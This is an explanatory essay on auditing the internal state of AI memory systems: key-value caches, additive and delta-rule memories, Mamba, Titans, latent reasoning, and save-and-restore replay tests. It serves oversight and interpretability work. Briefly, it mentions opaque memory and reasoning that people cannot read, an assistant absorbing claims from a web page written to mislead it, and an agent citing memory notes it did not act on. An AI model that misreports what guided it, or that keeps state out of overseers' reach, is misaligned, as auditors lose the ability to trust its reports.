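# Auditing the internal state of AI memory systems: what recording, reading and editing state transitions can establish

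## What it would mean to audit a model's internal state

An AI memory system is any part of an AI system that carries information from earlier inputs to later ones, so that an assistant can act in June on something its user mentioned in March. Auditing its internal state means recording what it carries, working out what the record contains, and checking by experiment whether the contents affect what the system does. Most assistants in use today store their memory as a file of notes in ordinary language, so an auditor can do much of the work by reading it. But researchers are also building systems whose memory consists of arrays of numbers, which an auditor can't read directly.

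The practical reason for such audits is that stored information can do more than inform an answer. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey systems whose behaviour depends on what they kept from earlier sessions. They describe failures that can go unnoticed, such as a cached credential that still grants access after the user meant it to lapse, or a deleted record that survives in a store derived from it. In the 435 works they coded, they found more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it, recovering it or giving it up.

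### State, transition and trajectory

The state of a system is everything it carries from one step to the next that can affect its later outputs. Write s_t for the state after step t and x_t for the input at step t. Then

s_t = f(s_(t-1), x_t)

where f is the rule by which the system combines what it carried with what has just come in. A state transition is the change from s_(t-1) to s_t when the system processes an input, and a trajectory is the sequence s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on over a run. (Writers on agents often use "trajectory" more widely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, include the agent's observations and actions in it.)

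The rule f differs between architectures, but whatever the rule, if s_(t-1) is the whole state, the past can influence the future only through it. Two runs with the same state, next input and random draws must therefore continue identically, however different their histories were.

A step can be short or long. Within a conversation, the natural step is one token, the word or piece of a word that a language model takes in or produces at a time. For an assistant that keeps notes on its user, it may be a whole session, with the notes file as s and the day's conversation as x. The division between s and f also depends on the design. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, belong to f as long as they stay fixed. Some designs keep changing some of the weights during use, and those weights belong to s because they carry information forward. An auditor who saves the notes but not the changing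 weights misses part of the state.

### Where a transformer keeps its state

Most large language models are transformers, networks whose stacked layers together turn a text into a prediction of its next token. The intermediate numbers a network computes while processing a token are called its activations. At each token position, the network starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The paper treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

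They also point out that the residual stream has no privileged coordinates. If the whole space were rotated, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave as before. So an auditor has no general reason to expect the 712th number in the vector to mean anything by itself, and would look for any content in directions, that is, weighted combinations of many numbers.

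The residual stream at a position holds intermediate results. An ordinary transformer carries forward a key-value cache computed from the residual stream, rather than the stream itself. At each layer, the model computes two vectors from the stream, a key and a value. Later positions use the keys to determine how much to draw on each earlier position, and the values provide the information they draw. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) explains that the model stores these vectors to avoid recomputing them for every earlier token each time it produces a new one.

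The cache was introduced to save computation, but it fits the definition of a state exactly. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes text generation as (h_t, o_t) = f(h_(t-1), x_t), where h_t is the cache and o_t is the final residual stream, which the model uses to compute next-token probabilities. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states as a proposition that the next cache depends only on the present cache and the incoming token. Earlier, in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) compared transformers with recurrent networks, an older family of models that update a hidden state as they read. They describe a transformer as a recurrent network whose hidden state can grow without limit.

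For an ordinary transformer with fixed weights, the transcript determines the state. Nobody can read a key-value cache directly, but anyone with the transcript and the model can rebuild it by running the same tokens through the same weights, apart from small differences in arithmetic. The transcript alone doesn't show how the model interpreted those tokens.

### Text memory and opaque memory

Text memory is stored state in words or another form that people can read directly, and opaque memory is all other stored state. Hu and colleagues divide memory further into token-level, parametric and latent memory. Token-level memory consists of discrete units outside the model that people can inspect and revise one by one. They find that it is the most common form and is typically easy to edit. Parametric memory, which is in the weights, and latent memory, which is in hidden states and other continuous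 representations, are both opaque.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research says that some models already form text-based memories and that future models might form opaque ones, for instance by storing particular activations and taking them in again as inputs to later work. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) lists several existing prototypes of non-textual memory, among them MemGen, which synthesises latent memory on demand, and MemoryLLM, which keeps a fixed-size pool of memory at each layer and updates it. Such memory is attractive because the agent doesn't have to write its history out and read it back in as tokens. In *NextMem* (2026), an encoder turns a text of n tokens into L vectors, with L far smaller than n.

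Why should text count as readable at all, given that to the model a token is also just a vector? Redwood Research takes over an argument from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah. Training first teaches a language model to predict text that people wrote, and for that purpose it helps if the model uses words roughly as people do. This gives a presumption in favour of reading the words at face value. It is no guarantee, and Redwood Research accepts that later training can make a model's written reasoning illegible in practice. (It uses the distinction to define a version of opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that does not pass through a point people can read.)

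Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) judge in *Learning to Remember* that memory outside the model has the strongest support for permissions, deletion logs and provenance, meaning the record of which inputs and operations produced a stored item. They judge that memory inside the model, which they take to include weights, activations and key-value caches, has the weakest support for auditability and deletion. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give part of the explanation in *Memory for Large Language Models*. They class recurrent states and key-value caches as implicit memory, which has no separate interface for reading, writing or looking things up. An engineer can easily copy a cache to disk, but the copy has no labelled entry for a particular fact, such as a user's allergies.

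### Five requirements

Suppose a user tells her assistant in March that she is allergic to peanuts. The assistant stores this in an opaque memory made up of thousands of numbers, which it loads at the start of every later conversation. In June she asks what to cook for dinner. To establish what the assistant remembers about her and correct any errors, an audit must meet five requirements: completeness, legibility, causal use, prediction and editability.

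A record is complete if it contains every persistent variable that is specific to the interaction and can affect the distribution of future outputs. *Transfiver* (2026), a design in which people and a model share an editable state, states this requirement as "nothing persistent outside S", where S is the saved state. Values that the model computes and discards within a step may be left out. An auditor can test for completeness by saving the weights and the state, restoring them in a fresh process, supplying the same next input with the same randomness, and checking whether the next state and the output are the same. If the assistant's recorded memory holds the peanut allergy and passes every other check, but an unlogged cache of past grocery orders carries the information that her son cannot eat eggs, the auditor's report will be correct about peanuts but will omit the egg allergy.

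Even a complete record may be unreadable. Legibility requires a readout, a method that turns the state into something a person can interpret. Without one, the auditor of the peanut memory can still make limited predictions and crude edits. The auditor can load the state into a copy of the assistant, ask for fifty dinner suggestions, and see that satay never comes up. Restoring the state saved in February, before the user mentioned the allergy, will bring satay back. But the auditor cannot find "allergic to peanuts" in the numbers, or notice a second fact that the fifty suggestions don't reveal.

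Causal use means that the model acts on what the auditor decoded. The usual decoding tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the same point, using "epiphenomenal" for information that is present in the activations but has no causal connection to the outputs. A probe might find the peanut allergy in the assistant's memory with perfect accuracy while the assistant avoids peanuts only because the user types "no nuts please" every time. The probe would still predict the assistant's suggestions well, because the allergy caused both the stored information and the typed request.

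This requirement also applies to text memory. *MemoSync* (2026), a system for managing an agent's written memory, includes an audit that gives each memory item one of four verdicts after the agent has run: the agent violated it, it shaped what the agent did, it did not apply, or it had no visible effect. In the worked example, a developer asks the agent to charge a test order, and the audit marks one item as violated because the amount in the transcript is 12.5. The developer makes the item mandatory for the next turn, and the amount then appears as 1250 cents. Anyone could have read that item before the first run, but the agent still did not follow it. The system also labels verdicts from its own check separately from those that rest on the agent's citations of its memory, which is sensible because an agent can cite a note it did not act on.

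For prediction, the auditor should be able to say something in advance about later behaviour, as well as show that the state had an influence in the cases tested. Suppose the stored allergy governs every recipe the assistant suggests, and editing it changes the recipes as it should. When the user asks for a table nearby, the assistant might still book a satay restaurant, because distance outweighs the allergy in that setting. The auditor would then have decoded the state correctly but forecast the booking wrongly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures a similar gap on questions about cause and effect. It compares how often a linear readout of the hidden state recovers the answer that the evidence supports with how often the model's yes-or-no output picks that answer. Where the readout scores much higher, someone who used it to forecast the model's answers would often be wrong.

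The state should also be editable, meaning that changing it changes behaviour as intended and leaves other behaviour alone. Suppose the user's doctor finds that almonds, not peanuts, were causing the trouble. A developer alters the stored numbers, and the assistant now avoids almonds and offers peanuts again, but it also stops treating her as a vegetarian. This could happen with a fixed-size memory that holds many facts in the same numbers. Zhoubian and colleagues list interference within the state among the main risks of memories that work by updating a recurrent state.

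An edit can also have no effect. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that researchers could read a syntactic property from a model's activations with a probe, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not change the model's behaviour at any strength they tried. Replacing one item's hidden state with another's did change behaviour at particular layers, so the state mattered even though the direction used to read the property could not be used to control behaviour.

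Some of the five requirements depend on others. Causal use concerns decoded content, so without legibility only a coarser version of it can hold, that the state as a whole makes a difference. Prediction depends on completeness, since an egg allergy missing from the record will eventually spoil a prediction about omelettes. Audits also differ in how much they need each requirement. Someone who has to honour a deletion request mainly needs completeness and editability, and could manage with poor legibility if restoring an earlier state were acceptable. Someone who wants warning of what an assistant will do next needs prediction, and may not need to edit anything.

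### Observing a state and intervening on it

An auditor can observe a state by recording it and analysing the record, or intervene by changing the state while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses this distinction to arrange methods on a ladder. Probing provides evidence of association. Evidence about the effects of interventions comes from setting an activation to a chosen value, patching one in from a different input, removing a component or adding a vector.

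An auditor might collect the memories of a thousand users and find that the assistant avoids peanuts wherever a probe detects a peanut allergy. But users with allergies also often mention them in conversation, so this pattern would appear whether or not the assistant used its memory. To tell whether it did, the auditor keeps the conversation fixed and changes only the stored allergy.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts two interventions on information that a probe has identified. Removing the information tests whether behaviour depends on it, while patching it in from another run tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Both rest on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated, according to *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability research. Removal must take out the whole target concept, and patching must not activate dormant parallel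 circuits. So if the assistant still avoids peanuts after a removal, the auditor does not yet know whether the assistant never used the memory or whether a second copy survived.

Investigating an accident raises an even harder question. The assistant suggested satay on the fourth of June and the user fell ill. Would it have suggested satay that evening if its memory of the allergy had been intact? This is a counterfactual about a single occasion, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that most counterfactual claims in the field are really results about interventions, stated in counterfactual form. A complete record would help, because an investigator could use that evening's state, input and random draws to rerun the exchange with one component of the state changed. However, the assistant might never have reached the altered state by itself.

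Control over a model's internal state means being able to change the model's behaviour predictably through that state. (In AI safety, the word also has a separate meaning, precautions meant to work even if a model tries to subvert them.) The change has to be predictable because adding random noise to the peanut memory would also change behaviour, without giving anyone control over it. A developer has control over the stored allergy if he can alter it and correctly predict which suggestions will change and which will stay the same.

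## How memory systems store and update state

If an assistant stores information about a user's peanut allergy in an array of numbers, an auditor needs to know how that information got there and how later conversations could change it. Both depend on the update rule, the function f that turns one state into the next. For most fixed-size memories, the rule can be written in a line or two, and an auditor can use it to work out what each step adds, what it erases and what would be worth logging.

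Most of these rules store associations. At each token the model computes a key k and a value v, as it does for a key-value cache, but it merges the pair into a fixed-size matrix S instead of keeping it. The model recalls a value by multiplying S by a query vector q to get Sq. A query equal to an earlier key should return the value stored with that key, but whether it does depends on what else the model has merged into S.

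### Additive writes

The simplest rule adds each new pair to whatever is already there:

S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

The term v k^T is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. This is the rule of linear attention, a substitute for the attention in transformers that needs less computation. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which a "slow" network learns to program the "fast" weights of another. The same array can therefore be described as either a recurrent state or a set of fast weights.

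In a small memory whose keys have two numbers and whose values have one, the state S is a row of two numbers that starts at (0, 0). Writing the value 3 under the key (1, 0) gives S = (3, 0), and a query with (1, 0) returns 3. Writing the value 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8) then adds (0.6, 0.8), which gives S = (3.6, 0.8). The first key now returns 3.6 instead of 3, and the second returns 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.8 instead of 1.

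The readings are wrong because the keys overlap. Their dot product is 0.6, so 0.6 of the second value is added to the first reading, and 0.6 of the first value is added to the second. Perpendicular keys would not have interfered, but a space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular keys. With more than d keys, some associations must mix, which is the capacity limit that Schlag and colleagues inferred for additive memories.

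Linear attention in its original form also keeps a vector z, the sum of the keys, and divides each reading by the dot product of z and the query (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026, *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*). In the example, z is (1.6, 0.8), and the two readings become 2.25 and 1.75. Each reading is now a weighted average of the stored values 3 and 1, so it stays between them but still mixes the two. An auditor who saved S without z would compute the wrong readings. Many later designs drop z and control the size of the state by other means.

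### Decay in Mamba

A purely additive memory never lets anything go. Mamba, a family of recurrent layers that can take the place of attention, shrinks the old state before adding to it:

s_t = A_t s_(t-1) + B_t x_t

Here x_t is the input to the layer, B_t determines where in the state it goes, and A_t determines how much of the old state survives. Mamba is "selective" because it uses the current input to compute B_t and the step size that governs the decay. A change of subject could therefore clear much of the state, while a filler word could leave it almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues note that Mamba-2 simplified A_t and that the resulting recurrence is equivalent to a form of linear attention. In that reading, B_t acts as a key and x_t as a value.

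Decay is easy to log and to interpret. The share of a write that survives is the product of all the decay factors applied after it. If the factor were 0.99 at every token, about 37 per cent of a write would remain after 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. An auditor with a record of the factors can compute these shares without decoding anything. But *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mamba-2 transition as a single number within each head (one of several parallel memories in a layer). That number shrinks everything in the head by the same proportion, so decay that weakens a stored peanut allergy weakens the head's other contents equally.

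### The delta rule

Neither of these rules takes account of what the memory already returns for a key. The delta rule reads the value currently under the key, compares it with the new value and writes a correction:

S_t = S_(t-1) + b_t (v_t - S_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T

Multiplying this out gives S_t = S_(t-1)(I - b_t k_t k_t^T) + b_t v_t k_t^T, where I is the identity matrix. Keys have length 1, and b_t sets how much of the correction is applied. When b_t = 1, reading the updated state with k_t returns exactly the new value v_t.

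In the two-write example, the first write again gives S = (3, 0). A query with the second key (0.6, 0.8) then returns 1.8, although nothing has been stored under that key yet. The target is 1, so the error is -0.8, and the rule adds -0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.48, -0.64). The state becomes (2.52, -0.64). The second key now returns 1, but the first returns 2.52 instead of 3.

A write under k changes the reading under any other key k' by b times the error times the dot product of k and k'. In this example, the change is -0.8 × 0.6 = -0.48. A write therefore disturbs every memory whose key overlaps with k, and trying to remove an item through the same rule would disturb them too.

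The delta rule still has the clear advantage that it leaves the memory unchanged when an association is already stored, because the difference to be written is zero (*Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, 2025). If the user mentions her allergy twice, an additive memory doubles the stored value from 3 to 6, while a delta memory with b = 1 keeps it at 3. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) reports that the rule gives better memory capacity than additive writing and performs better in several domains.

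An observer can log the key, the value, b and the error at each step. A large error can mean that the user has contradicted something she said earlier, but it can also come from overlap between keys. In the example, no earlier value was stored under the second key, so the error of -0.8 came entirely from overlap with the first. An error near zero is also ambiguous, because a log that recorded only changes to the state would contain no trace of the second mention of the allergy.

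With the full log, an auditor can split a state into the contributions of individual writes. In the example, the first write added (3, 0), which the second write's factor (I - k k^T) changed to (1.92, -1.44). The second write also added (0.6, 0.8). The first key now returns 2.52, of which 1.92 comes from the first write and 0.6 from the second. In a real model, this method traces a reading back only to a write in one layer. Keys and values in higher layers depend on many earlier tokens, so a write at the word "peanuts" may carry content from the previous sentence.

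### Adding decay to the delta rule

Gated DeltaNet combines both ideas. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) writes its update in two steps, first shrinking the state by a factor a_t and then applying the delta rule to what is left:

D_t = a_t S_(t-1)

S_t = D_t + b_t (v_t - D_t k_t) k_t^T

The order matters because the rule measures the error against the shrunken state. Suppose a is 0.5 at the second write of the example. The state (3, 0) shrinks to (1.5, 0), and the second key returns 0.9. The error is +0.1, compared with -0.8 without decay. So after decay halves the first memory, the correction raises it slightly. An auditor who saw only the states before and after the write could not easily tell how much of the loss came from decay and how much from the new fact.

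The table shows the result of the same two writes under four rules. For rules that include decay, the decay factor at the second write is 0.5.

| Rule | Final state | Reading under (1, 0), written as 3 | Reading under (0.6, 0.8), written as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (3.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Additive with decay | (2.1, 0.8) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Delta rule | (2.52, -0.64) | 2.52 | 1 |
| Delta rule with decay | (1.56, 0.08) | 1.56 | 1 |

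Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, refines this by giving each coordinate of the key its own decay factor. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that KDA can preserve some dimensions while clearing others, although a single number b still controls the correction. In the example, the first memory lies wholly in the first coordinate, so halving only the second coordinate would leave it intact, while halving only the first would cut it to 1.5. To determine what a KDA layer has lost, an observer has to log a vector of decay factors at each token and know which coordinates each memory occupies.

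### Recurrent layers in current large models

Some of the largest open-weight models already use these rules. Kimi (2026) lists KDA as one of the two architectural updates in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi's model card says that 69 of the 93 layers use KDA and the other 24 a form of ordinary attention. K3.1 Pro followed in November 2026. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that it keeps all 69 KDA layers and changes only the other 24, which now select up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. Siems and colleagues list several other recent language models that use Gated DeltaNet or KDA.

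*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models built mostly from Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only a few of their sub-networks for each token, with a small number of attention layers in between. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) scales this hybrid design to 550 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes newer hybrids that start from Nemotron 3 weights.

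Each Mamba layer in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has 64 heads, with a head dimension of 64 and a state dimension of 128. Recording the state once therefore means storing 524,288 numbers per layer, however long the text is.

In a hybrid model, the recurrent matrices are only part of the state. The attention layers also keep a cache with separate entries for earlier tokens, so they may still be able to retrieve the original sentence even if later writes have blurred the allergy in the KDA layers. An auditor who finds a fact missing from the recurrent state therefore can't conclude that the model has lost it.

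### Different histories, same state

Running the additive example in the opposite order, with the value 1 first and the 3 second, gives the same state, (3.6, 0.8), and the same vector z, because addition doesn't depend on order. No analysis of the final numbers could therefore recover which fact came first. The matrix doesn't determine the number of writes either, since a single write of about 3.69 under the key (0.976, 0.217) would also produce (3.6, 0.8).

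The delta rule is sensitive to order. The original order gave (2.52, -0.64), while reversing the two writes gives (3, 0.8). But a later write can still erase an earlier one. Suppose the assistant stores 7 under (1, 0), the user corrects it, and the assistant stores 3 under the same key with b = 1. The state is then (3, 0), the same as if 7 had never been stored.

Even a record of the latest write may not be enough to recover the state before it. With b = 1, the factor (I - k k^T) removes everything the state held along the key's direction. The second write in the example changed the state from (3, 0) to (2.52, -0.64), but it would have produced the same result from (6, 4). Siems and colleagues explain that the factor leaves the old state unchanged when b is 0, removes one direction when b is 1, and reflects the state when b is 2. An auditor could undo the reflection by applying it again.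 Their variant of KDA allows transitions that rotate the state, which are also reversible.

Some tasks require a memory to discard its history. Siems and colleagues test models on parity, where the model has to track whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. A state that holds only the answer must be the same after two ones as after four. Any memory of fixed size and precision has finitely many possible states, but the number of possible histories is unlimited, so some histories must share a state.

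A complete record of the state is enough to predict an assistant's behaviour, but it may not be enough to establish where the assistant's information came from. For example, a user may have told the assistant about her allergy, or the assistant may have picked up the claim from a web page written to mislead it. If the model computed the same keys and values in both cases, an auditor could not tell them apart from the state alone. An auditor who has the transcript can rerun it and recover the whole trajectory, but if the developer keeps only the compact state, that history is permanently lost.

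### Memory that learns by gradient descent

The delta rule is a step of gradient descent, a common method for training machine learning models. Zhang and colleagues start from the squared error ½|Sk - v|², which measures how badly the memory S recalls v from k. Its gradient with respect to S, the direction in which the error grows fastest, is (Sk - v)k^T. Subtracting b times this gradient from S gives the delta rule. Test-time training replaces the matrix S with a neural network and trains that network while the model is in use.

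Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, apply it to a transformer's own weights. The model tries to predict each next token of the text it is reading, computes its loss ℓ_t, and adjusts the weights W:

W_t = W_(t-1) - η ∇ℓ_t(W_(t-1))

where η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ_t is the gradient of the loss. Their full method takes one such step for every batch of about 1,000 tokens. It changes only the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, and only in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of those blocks also gets a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before deployment. Attention over the last 8,000 or so tokens covers material that has not yet reached the weights. With models of 3 billion parameters, they found that the method made use of longer contexts as well as full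 attention did, which Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet did not, and that it ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens.

Such a memory stores whatever helps to predict the text. Tandon and colleagues want the model to keep important information and leave out many details, so a fact that rarely helps with prediction may leave little trace. The method also has no keys that an auditor could use as queries. An auditor could save the weights before and after each step, along with the loss. But each step averages the gradients of about a thousand tokens, so the auditor would have to recompute those gradients one by one to find which sentence caused the change.

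Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, keeps keys and values but stores the associations in a small neural network. In *Titans* (2025) the gradient serves as a measure of surprise: if the memory already predicts the value well, the gradient is small and little changes. The update also includes momentum, so that a surprising input goes on affecting later steps, and a decay term for forgetting. Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, write out the rule, which in the notation used here is

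m_t = γ_t m_(t-1) - η_t ∇ℓ_t(W_(t-1))

W_t = (1 - α_t) W_(t-1) + m_t

The model computes the three coefficients from the input: η_t scales the response to the current surprise, γ_t sets how much of the previous momentum carries over, and α_t sets how much of the old memory decays.

Momentum adds a second variable, m, to the state, and an auditor could easily miss it. In the earlier two-write example, with the simple matrix memory, η = 1, γ = 0.5 and no decay, both W and m are (3, 0) after the first write. At the second write the correction is still (-0.48, -0.64), but the update also includes half of the old momentum, so W becomes (4.02, -0.64). If someone had saved only W after the first write, then restored it later and started m at zero, the same second write would have produced (2.52, -0.64), even though the saved weights were correct.

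*Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the complete recurrent state of such a model as the fast weights, master accumulators, optimiser buffers and attention caches. The accumulators and buffers hold running quantities, such as momentum, that the training procedure carries from step to step. The paper's reported state size counts only the fast weights, so an auditor who relied on that figure would save too little. In the paper's own design, all layers write to one shared memory, and the system sums their contributions at the end of each chunk of text. This lets a deep layer pass information to a shallow one in the next chunk, but an auditor can't tell from the combined update which layer contributed what.

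Waide and Lieck tested a Titans memory on a task in which an agent had to repeat instructions after a delay. The memory bridged gaps 20 times longer than the attention window. With up to ten instructions to recall, it performed perfectly when each instruction and each later request carried a matching label. When the agent got only a single signal to begin, it did poorly, though better than chance. Their explanation is that a query must resemble the key used to store the information. They suspect that the approach's biggest limitation is that new writes destroy old content. They also plotted the coefficients over time, which anyone running such a model could log.

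The Google researchers did not publish their code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built their own version to check the claims. On a film recommendation task, adding the memory raised a standard ranking score from 0.34 to 0.43, but an established model without such a memory scored 0.45. On predicting masked words in news articles, the full system roughly matched a comparable transformer and performed worse without the memory. They attribute the weaker results mainly to chunking, which cuts the input into short pieces. Hardware limits restricted them to chunks of 32 to 128 tokens, and larger chunks worked better.

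Their last experiment bears most directly on auditing. They froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory weights on new text. After 50 epochs, or passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training it slowly declined. One explanation they offer is that the frozen parts kept producing the old keys and values while the memory moved away from them. The models were small, and individual predictions may have changed even though accuracy was stable. Still, someone watching the weights would have logged many updates that barely affected performance, so the size of a change in the memory is a poor guide to how much the model has learned.

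### Latent thoughts and stored activations

The designs so far update their memory as they read, but a model can also generate new state while it works on a problem. A reasoning model normally does this in words, by choosing a token that becomes its next input. Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought") instead takes the hidden vector the model would have used to choose a token and feeds that back in as the next input. CODI works similarly, but it trains the network to match, without the words, what the same network computes when it reasons in writing.

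A latent thought can carry much more information than a word. For scale, Kimi K3, which is not a latent-thought model, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, while each of its hidden vectors has 7,168 numbers. In a transformer that reasons with latent thoughts, each thought also leaves keys and values in the cache, so later thoughts don't overwrite earlier ones. An auditor can log and count the vectors, and can also regenerate them from the question and the weights if the model picks nothing at random between them. However, there is no written reasoning to compare them with, and only experiments can show whether the model relies on them for its answer.

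Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *Memoir*, combined latent reasoning with a delta-rule memory and tested whether the model should write to that memory while reasoning. They trained two versions of a very small model, with about 82,000 parameters, to recall associations whose keys overlapped heavily. One version updated its memory at every internal step, and the other only between passes. After 240 training steps, the version that wrote while reasoning recalled 52 per cent of the items and the other recalled 66 per cent. After 960 steps, both recalled every item. Jaber and Jaber caution that the first version made about seven times as many writes, so interference from the number of writes could explain the gap. One snapshot per token is too coarse for auditing a model that writes while reasoning, because its memory may change several times between tokens.

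Test-time training, Titans, latent thoughts and stored activations remain research designs. Redwood Research mentioned stored activations as a possible future form of memory. Memorizing Transformers are a precedent; Jaber and Jaber note that they retain selected keys and values from one segment of a text to the next. A store of this kind would avoid some of the problems with matrices because its entries would stay separate. Adding one would not alter the others, an engineer could label each with its date and source, and forgetting would mean deleting entries. But each entry would still be a vector that nobody can read directly, and if a query matched several entries, the model might blend their contents, which would reintroduce interference during recall.

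## Recording state so that a run can be replayed and traced

Some past events can't be recovered from a compact state, so a developer has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong. The record must contain enough information to restore the system to an earlier state, and an auditor needs a way to check that it does.

### The save-and-restore test

The basic test of whether a recording is complete is to restore the saved weights and state in a fresh process, give the copy the same input and random draws, and check whether it continues as the original does. The comparison should include the scores the model gives to possible next tokens as well as the text, because two runs can produce the same text even when their scores differ.

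A mismatch means that something outside the record affected the result, often a part of the service that people don't usually think of as memory. The server may hold a cache from an earlier session. The fresh process may not have loaded a customer's adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for that customer's use. The retrieval index the assistant searches may have changed since the snapshot. Saving only the seed of the random number generator that picks tokens is not enough if the generator has already produced numbers, because restarting it from the seed begins the sequence again. It is also easy to leave out the momentum in a Titans memory, or the last few inputs that Mamba layers keep for a short convolution, which are stored separately from the large state array. The auditor can find out what was missing by restoring the possible causes one at a time until the runs agree.

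The test can also pass when the record is incomplete. If the copy and the original use the same retrieval index, both will find the same grocery orders, even if the index is missing from the saved files. The copy therefore has to run without access to outside services, or with frozen versions of them saved in the record. One matching step is weak evidence, because an unrecorded egg allergy won't affect the output until someone asks about omelettes. The definition in *Transfiver* covers every possible continuation, so a single mismatch shows that a record doesn't meet it, but no number of trials can confirm that a record does.

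### Rounding errors that depend on other users

Even a complete record can fail this test on ordinary hardware. Computers hold these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 - 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000 before the subtraction. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

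Adding numbers in a fixed order would give the same rounding every time, but servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the hardware groups its sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab think this often explains the variation users see. Even when the computation is repeatable for a given batch, users can't control which other requests are in it. *BlockLock* (2026) describes how a change in those other requests can change which of two tokens the model chooses, after which the rest of the text is different. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), outputs can also differ with the type and number of GPUs, the processors that run these models, even when the weights, prompt and software are identical and the model always takes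 its top-scoring token.

The auditor can measure the noise by running the original system twice from the same point under normal load. The auditor then treats the copy as a match if it differs from the original by no more than the two original runs differ from each other. But a tolerance wide enough to absorb rounding could also hide a small real influence, such as a cache that makes omelettes slightly less likely.

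If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, any difference between a run and its replay is evidence that the record is missing something. *BlockLock* gets bit-for-bit identical outputs by keeping the shape of the batch fixed. *LLM-42* (2026) enforces repeatability only for requests that need it, such as audits, so it doesn't slow down every request. A verifier checks the tokens, and the system goes back and corrects any mismatch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) draws on such work to call bit-exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem. That seems right for anyone who controls the servers.

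Outsiders who reach a model over the internet don't have the control needed to replay a run exactly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for finding which step caused an agent to fail, therefore records every model output and reports how often a rerun chooses the same action. The paper notes that a local model can be replayed exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

### Storing states or recomputing them

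A developer who can replay a run exactly doesn't need to store its states, which saves a lot of storage for recurrent models. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of Mamba-2 has 64 layers, each with a state of 5,120 by 128 numbers, so one complete state is about 42 million numbers, or 84 megabytes at 16 bits each. Storing the state after every token of a 100,000-token run would take 8.4 terabytes, while storing the tokens themselves as 4-byte identifiers takes 0.4 megabytes.

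The developer could compromise between these extremes by logging the numbers that each Mamba-2 update depends on, which are far fewer than those in the state it changes. In one layer of this model, an update depends on 5,120 inputs, the 128 numbers of B_t and one step size for each of the 80 heads. Alternatively, the developer could save a full state every thousand tokens and recompute the ones in between.

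| What the developer keeps | Size for 100,000 tokens | Work needed to recover any one state |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | 8.4 TB | None |
| The numbers that determine each update | About 68 GB | Apply the updates in order |
| The tokens, and a state every 1,000 tokens | About 8.4 GB | Run the model over at most 999 tokens |
| The tokens alone | 0.4 MB | Run the model from the beginning |

Transformers are different because a key-value cache only grows. The final cache contains every earlier one, so saving it once preserves the whole trajectory.

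Recomputing a state requires the developer to keep the exact weights, any adapters, and software that does the sums in the original order for as long as somebody might want an audit. A replay that processes the whole transcript at once may group the sums differently from the original run, which produced the answer one token at a time, and this can change the recomputed state. Random draws matter less because the transcript shows which tokens the model picked. But they do matter if the model adds random noise to its latent thoughts, because the transcript doesn't contain the noisy thoughts that result.

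Henry (2026) argues in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that nobody can feasibly keep everything a model computes, and that probes for particular concepts are a reasonable substitute. That's persuasive for monitoring a model as it runs. For a later investigation, the objection to storage is much weaker if the developer can recompute the same values on demand.

### Sealed records

Replay settles a dispute only if both sides trust the record. A developer who wanted to conceal something could edit the recorded tokens and recompute states that match.

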